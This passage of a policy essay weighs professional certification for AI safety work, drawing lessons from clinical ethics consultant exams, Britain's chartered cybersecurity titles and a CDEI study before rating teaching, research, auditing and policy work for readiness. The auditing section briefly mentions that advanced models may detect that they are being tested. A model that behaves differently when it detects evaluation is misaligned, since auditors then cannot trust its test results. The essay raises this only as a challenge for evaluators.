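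The society first tried to assess consultants through portfolios. In 2013 its task force proposed that candidates submit letters of evaluation and written accounts of their cases, then take an oral exam. Joseph Fins, Eric Kodish and colleagues tested the first step on 23 portfolios in *A Pilot Evaluation of Portfolios for Quality Attestation of Clinical Ethics Consultants* (2016). They found that the method was feasible and that scores varied enough to distinguish between candidates. But portfolios take experts a long time to read, and the pilot was too small to show whether candidates with high scores gave patients better help.

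The society then created and funded a separate commission to run a written exam. The first exam, in November 2018, had 138 candidates, according to Bruce, Feudtner and colleagues in *Developing, Administering, and Scoring the Healthcare Ethics Consultant Certification Examination*. The credential, Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified (HEC-C), requires a bachelor's degree, 400 hours of experience in the previous four years, and a pass in a 110-question multiple-choice exam, according to a Baylor College of Medicine blog. The experience requirement averages about two hours a week.

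Antommaria, Feudtner and colleagues, who were members of the commission, defended these choices in *The Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified Program* (2020). The commission based the exam on a study of consultants' work, and question writers had to justify each right answer from a standard work in the field. Candidates could check answers against these works, but critics pointed out that the commission had not used a formal consensus process to choose them. A reading list can therefore make one group's preferences look like general agreement, even if every question is fair to people who have read it.

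Horner and colleagues (2020), in *What the HEC-C?*, described the programme's benefits and weaknesses after taking the first exam themselves. In the full title of a commentary, *Certification Assesses Minimal Competency for Healthcare Ethics Consultants*, Wasson (2020) also asked how to assess interpersonal skills. Antommaria and colleagues accepted that better tests of communication and reasoning would be welcome, but they kept multiple-choice questions because assessors often score candidates inconsistently on simulated cases and in-person assessment costs candidates more.

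Other critics object to standardisation itself. Bishop and colleagues feared that consultants would follow a procedure instead of attending to the particular patient. *Phenomenology, Saudi Arabia, and an argument for the standardization of clinical ethics* replies that consultants can follow a common procedure and still exercise judgement. This is plausible, but the paper bases it on confidence in ethicists' training rather than on observation of how certified consultants behave.

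There is very little evidence that certifying ethics consultants improves their consultations. *Update on National Certification for Individuals Who Perform Ethics Consults* reports that the commission had certified 209 people from 225 applications, and that 29 percent of surveyed candidates had found the exam harder than expected. These figures show interest in the credential but don't measure its effect on patients. Antommaria and colleagues acknowledged that few studies had linked consultants' degrees or experience to the quality of their work.

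Researchers have studied the quality of clinical ethics consultations more than the effect of consultants' credentials. *Evaluating assessment tools of the quality of clinical ethics consultations* analysed 104 articles from 1992 to 2019 and found that certifying or accrediting consultants was the main reason for assessing them. *To evaluate the effectiveness of health care ethics consultation* reports a trial in Taiwan that randomly assigned intensive-care patients to receive a consultation or only the usual care. All the consultants had doctorates and more than ten years of clinical training, so a benefit would not show that a certificate made a difference. A direct test would assign similar cases at random to certified and uncertified consultants.

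A divided field can write an exam about good procedure, as clinical ethics has done, but this method only partly suits AI safety. An ethics consultant can do her job well whichever treatment the family chooses, whereas a model tester who follows an accepted procedure but misses a dangerous ability has failed at the most important part of her job. Examiners could check that the tester looked for signs that the model had already seen the test questions, and that she reported her uncertainty, but the certificate should say that it covers only procedure.

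### People whom a qualification shuts out

Professional status can attract people to a field by making its jobs and career paths easier to understand. It can also keep people out through fees and study time, or push out workers who have to qualify for jobs they already do. The National Research Council committee was especially worried that these barriers would exclude self-taught hackers, some of whom were among the most effective people in cybersecurity.

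AI safety relies partly on people who taught themselves or changed careers, so requiring a degree would exclude some current researchers. Fees can exclude people too. IAPP's $799 governance exam would cost someone who earns $400 a month about two months' pay. Citizenship rules, supervised test centres and English-language exams can exclude people in other countries even when the fee is low.

The closure of Black medical schools before and after Flexner's report is a warning about how long the effects of setting qualifications can last. In interviews for the UK government's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025*, some employers, recruiters and trainers worried that compulsory professional standards would make it harder for beginners to find work and force them to specialise too early. These were predictions, since most British cybersecurity jobs had no such requirement.

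Careful entry rules can reduce the problem. The clinical ethics commission found that 58 percent of consultants in a workforce survey performed ten or fewer formal consultations a year, so it required hours of experience instead of a minimum number of cases. A case minimum would have favoured people at large hospitals. The commission required only a bachelor's degree because most of the people surveyed had no higher degree. An AI safety certifying body could let anyone take the exam, set fees by income, and accept published code or test reports as evidence of experience.

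A credential can also help outsiders. A talented programmer in a country without an AI safety organisation can't get a reference from a well-known researcher, but she might be able to take an exam. New grades of practitioner can widen entry too. The committee gave the example of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who expanded the primary care workforce. These benefits are most likely if employers accept other evidence of ability as well as the credential.

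### Who decides what competence means

AI companies could influence an exam without bribing or pressuring anyone. Suppose a certifying body asks 200 people who test AI models to rate the importance of possible exam topics, and 120 of them work for AI companies. The company employees give "finding weaknesses in a developer's safety claims" an average of 2 out of 5, and the other 80 people give it 4.5. The overall average is 3, so a cut-off of 3.5 would remove the topic even though the people outside the companies consider it essential.

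Large funders can influence the result earlier, by paying for the courses and fellowships that produce the people surveyed. Members of one school of thought can influence it by filling the expert panel. Safety researchers and industry respondents disagreed widely in Field's survey, so the makeup of the panel matters.

There is little direct evidence that any company or funder has captured an AI safety qualification, partly because few such qualifications exist. The concern is based on incentives. Leland's model predicts that a profession will set its own standard too high, but AI companies might prefer a different error, an exam that rewards familiarity with their methods and seldom tests whether candidates know when to refuse to approve a release.

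A certifying body can limit this influence by publishing each group's ratings separately and keeping any topic that one group considers essential, unless the panel gives a written reason for dropping it. It can also limit how many board members have ties to the same company or funder. Bruce and colleagues described the clinical ethics commission as "functionally autonomous", although a professional society created and paid for it. A board with outside funding can still make independent decisions, but the funder should not be able to remove a member over an unwelcome decision.

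Several competing certifiers would make it harder for any one group to control the field. But they would have a reason to attract candidates by making their exams easier, so competition works only if someone checks the certifiers.

### A title that reassures without protecting

Certification can make an organisation less safe if managers supervise certified staff less. Suppose uncertified testers make a serious mistake in 10 percent of their reports. Their company reviews half of the reports, chosen at random, and catches 80 percent of the mistakes in them, so 6 percent of all reports still contain a serious mistake. The company then replaces the testers with certified ones, who make serious mistakes in only 8 percent of reports, and stops the reviews. The share of reports with an uncaught serious mistake rises from 6 to 8 percent, even though the new testers are better.

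Clinical ethicists have raised similar worries about their own certificate, the HEC-C. In *More Than 300 Clinical Ethicists Have Earned HEC-C Credential*, Horner said some job postings already required it and called this potentially dangerous because the exam seemed to set only a minimum level of knowledge. She expected recruiters to assume that the certificate meant as much as passing a nurse's licensing exam. Antommaria and colleagues agreed that hospitals should not hire on the certificate alone, and that certification cannot stop people from taking on work beyond their skill.

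These warnings do not include measurements of harm. The evidence from other occupations is mixed. In New York schools, teachers' certification was almost no help in predicting their results, while licensing midwives appears to have reduced maternal deaths. Testers of advanced AI have fewer proven methods to learn than midwives did, so the evidence on teachers may be a better guide to how well certificates would predict testers' performance.

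The best protection is to check certified people's work and publish the results. If an independent laboratory re-tested a random 5 percent of the systems that certified testers had approved, the public could see how often the testers were wrong. The certifying body should also print on the certificate what the exam did not cover. An employer who reads "did not test ability to detect deception" is less likely to give the holder sole charge of a test for deception.

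### The cost of waiting

Employers need people now and will use the certificates available. Once they ask for a weak certificate in job advertisements, students pay for it and course providers teach towards it. A better certificate introduced five years later has to compete with one that recruiters already know.

Suppose 200 people hold a strict AI safety certificate and 80 percent of them are competent. Another 800 hold a lenient one, and 40 percent of them are competent. An employer who can't tell the two certificates apart can only go by the overall rate, which is 480 competent holders out of 1,000, or 48 percent. Holders of the strict certificate then get little reward for passing a harder exam, so fewer people will take it, and the overall rate will fall below 48 percent.

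British cybersecurity provides some evidence that buyers can struggle to judge providers. In the UK government survey, 40 percent of charities, 23 percent of businesses and 13 percent of public bodies that outsourced some of their cybersecurity lacked confidence in judging whether providers offered value for money. Interviewees described the market as confusing and fragmented. About 2,500 people a year enter the recruitment pool through certification and private training, compared with about 6,000 graduates, so short qualifications already matter to employers.

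Clinical ethics also waited a long time, with two decades between its first core competencies and its first certification exam. Nearly all American hospitals already had ethics committees when that period began. Consultants' training varied widely, and patients had no national credential to judge them by. Nobody has shown how many patients this harmed, so the delay is evidence that patients lacked information, but not of any particular loss of safety.

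If hardly anyone wants an AI safety exam, its provider can drop it, as happened with the software engineering exam. Lawmakers would find it harder to repeal a compulsory licence, because people who had paid to qualify would defend it. A small voluntary trial is therefore less risky than a licence, although a poor exam with "safety" in its name could still discredit a better one.

Organisations can reduce the harm from delaying qualifications without certifying anyone or waiting for researchers to agree on the whole field. Employers could publish the work tests they use, with examples of strong and weak answers. A consumer group could compare existing certificates by the skills they test, the supervision of their exams and their pass rates. Regulators could act against sellers who claim that a beginners' course produces experts.

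### Britain's chartered cybersecurity titles

The British government chose to back the UK Cyber Security Council before cybersecurity had become a settled profession. The Council received a Royal Charter in 2022. Henneker, its chief operating officer, writes in *Tackling the Cyber Skills Gap* that it awards four titles: Associate, Practitioner, Principal and Chartered. Applicants register in one of eight specialisms, such as security testing or incident response, under a common standard of competence and ethics. The Council's separate specialisms reflect differences between jobs, as the American committee had advised.

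Registration was voluntary. The government considered giving the professional standards legal force but decided against it after a consultation, according to Computer Weekly's *Government won't regulate on professional cyber standards* (2022). In the foreword to the UK government's *Embedding standards and pathways across the cyber profession by 2025* (2022), the minister Julia Lopez still called the Council central to creating a diverse, world-class profession.

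The UK Cyber Security Council's first registered group had just over 100 members from pilot schemes, according to National Technology News' *Cyber Security Council welcomes first cohort of chartered professionals*. The Council's *Trustee Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 March 2025* (2025) records 386 approvals in that year, up from 231 the year before. The register reached 1,000 by the end of 2025, equal to about 0.7 percent of the roughly 143,000 cybersecurity workers Britain had at the end of 2024. ISC2, whose certifications are much older, told Parliament that it had 10,000 British members.

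69 percent of cybersecurity firms had heard of the Council, so lack of awareness doesn't seem to be the main reason for low uptake. Some people interviewed for the government's study expected the titles to duplicate existing certificates and add to their costs. Others liked the clear progression between grades. Interviewees also thought employers' willingness to pay for registration would depend on how widely people adopted the titles and how much customers asked for them.

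The Council also depended on public money. Titles brought in about £223,000 of its £1.5 million income, and most of the rest came from a government grant. Two public schemes helped 306 people pay for registration. The trustees thought the Council could meet its costs for at least another year but reported "material uncertainty" about whether its commercial income would grow as planned. A new AI safety body, with far fewer potential members, would probably need a subsidy for longer.

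Part of the system then became compulsory without a new law. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) runs CHECK, a scheme for penetration testers, who attack a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. In November 2024 the NCSC's *CHECK Scheme Standard* replaced approved exams with the Council's titles. Team leaders had to hold a title by March 2025 and other team members by March 2026, according to CREST's *CHECK Team Leader and Member requirements are changing*. The first deadline probably accounts for some of that year's growth in registrations.

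The government thus required the title for one well-defined job but not for most cybersecurity work. But some organisations want to go further. The Council hopes that all cybersecurity professionals will have to register. In January 2026 The Cyber Scheme (2026) proposed amendments to a cybersecurity bill that used the words "have regard to" about the titles, which is weaker than a direct requirement. The Cyber Scheme is one of four bodies that the Council licenses to assess applicants, so it could gain if more people applied.

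To make entry easier, the Council opened its Associate title in April 2026 to people looking for their first cybersecurity job (Salivio, 2026, *UK cyber council launches title for first-time entrants*). It also planned to study the value and impact of its titles in 2025–26. The registration figures cannot show whether registered testers find more weaknesses than others. CHECK could help answer this by having several teams, some registered before the deadline and some not, test identical systems with known faults.

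### Conditions in other sectors

In early 2023 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government unit, interviewed experts in cybersecurity, aerospace, sustainability, nuclear safety, bioethics and medical devices. Its *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) concludes that certification was consistently among the last parts of a governance system to mature. Certifiers first needed principles, technical standards and accepted ways to check whether someone met them.

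CDEI wanted discussions about certification to start before all of these were finished, so that people writing standards and people designing certificates could influence one another. At the time, for example, ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems was still awaiting approval. A certificate in using it would have been premature, but certifiers could already have told its drafters which requirements were too vague to check.

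Regulation created demand for certification in aerospace, nuclear safety and medical devices, where certificates helped people and organisations show that they met the requirements. Elsewhere, firms paid for voluntary certification because it helped them stand out. CDEI notes that accidents are extremely rare in aerospace and nuclear power, but those industries also have inspections, engineering standards and strong regulators, so their low accident rates can't be attributed to certification alone.

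CDEI's interviewees described a balance between robustness and flexibility. A certifier has to resist pressure to approve people who don't meet the standard, but must also change the standard when it finds a problem. Schemes for certifying sustainable products had complaints procedures, and scandals had prompted some reforms. Without such checks, certifiers may compete to offer the easiest approval, which damages trust in good certificates as well as bad ones. CDEI therefore favoured removing certifiers that perform badly.

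Setting entry requirements for new certifiers is also difficult. Expensive accreditation may keep a small organisation with better tests out of the market, but a cheap and superficial process won't stop careless certifiers. CDEI also wanted developers, buyers, civil society groups and affected users to take part from the start. Its account is a useful checklist, but it doesn't give the number of interviews or compare similar schemes that succeeded and failed, so it can't show which condition matters most.

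### A test of readiness

These cases suggest six questions about a proposed qualification. Three come from the American cybersecurity study: whether there is a defined job, whether its skills will last, and whether there is evidence of poor work. Clinical ethics adds a fourth, whether people who disagree can mark work in the same way. The fifth, from the arguments about exclusion and control, is whether the body in charge is independent and open to capable outsiders. The sixth is whether someone will check holders' later work, because such evidence is lacking for both HEC-C holders and Britain's chartered professionals.

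| Question | Introductory teaching | Technical research | Auditing | Policy work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a defined job? | Yes | No, there are several | Yes, for narrow systems | No |
| Would examiners from rival camps give similar marks? | Mostly, on explanations | On basic methods only | Mostly, for narrow systems | On facts and law only |
| Will most of the content last until renewal? | Yes, for the core | No | Partly | Partly |
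| Is there evidence of poor work that a credential could reduce? | Very little | Very little | Some | Very little |
| Could an independent body run it and keep entry open? | Yes | With difficulty | Yes, with outside money | With difficulty |
| Could someone check holders' later work? | Yes | Slowly | Yes | Hardly |

The answers are judgements, and a good study could change several of them. An area that lacks a defined job, consistent marking or lasting content is not ready for a certification exam. If there is no evidence of poor work, any credential should stay voluntary. Problems with independence, access or follow-up are reasons to redesign the scheme before it opens.

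Introductory teaching is ready for a modest voluntary certificate. A facilitator's job is fairly clear, and people with different views of AI risk could agree on whether she explains an argument accurately. The assessment might be a recorded discussion in which she has to present a view she rejects and answer an unexpected question. Two assessors who disagree about AI risk could mark it, and course providers could test her students several months later. Nobody has shown that uncertified facilitators teach badly, so there is no good reason to ban them, and a ban would close many student groups.

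Technical research is not ready for a qualification. Someone who studies the inside of a model may share few daily tasks with someone who designs controls for AI agents, and both may need new methods next year. Researchers also judge one another partly by whether their ideas prove useful, which can take years to find out. Employers already test the programming, statistics and experimental design skills that an exam could cover. A shared bank of work tests would save employers time and help unknown applicants, without suggesting that anyone has defined what makes a safety researcher competent.

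The case for certification is strongest for auditing, at least of narrow systems such as tools that sort job applications. As in digital forensics, auditors work for people who rely on their reports, and examiners can give every candidate the same flawed system and count the faults each one finds. A module on statistics would stay current longer than one on a particular law, so the two could have different renewal dates. Re-testing a sample of audited systems would show whether certified auditors do better than uncertified ones. Certification in auditing the most advanced models should wait, because specialists still disagree about how to interpret test results when a model may have detected that it is being tested. Until then, a government could require each audit team to pass a practical exercise before each contract.

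**Policy work** is the least ready for a qualification. It includes drafting laws, advising ministers, studying international agreements and campaigning, and people who do it often disagree because they value different things. Clinical ethicists had a recognisable procedure to describe, the consultation, but policy workers share no equivalent. An examiner could fairly ask what the EU's AI law requires or how an export control works, but could not fairly fail someone for opposing either. A short course with a test on current law would help a new adviser, and its certificate should carry a date because the law may change.
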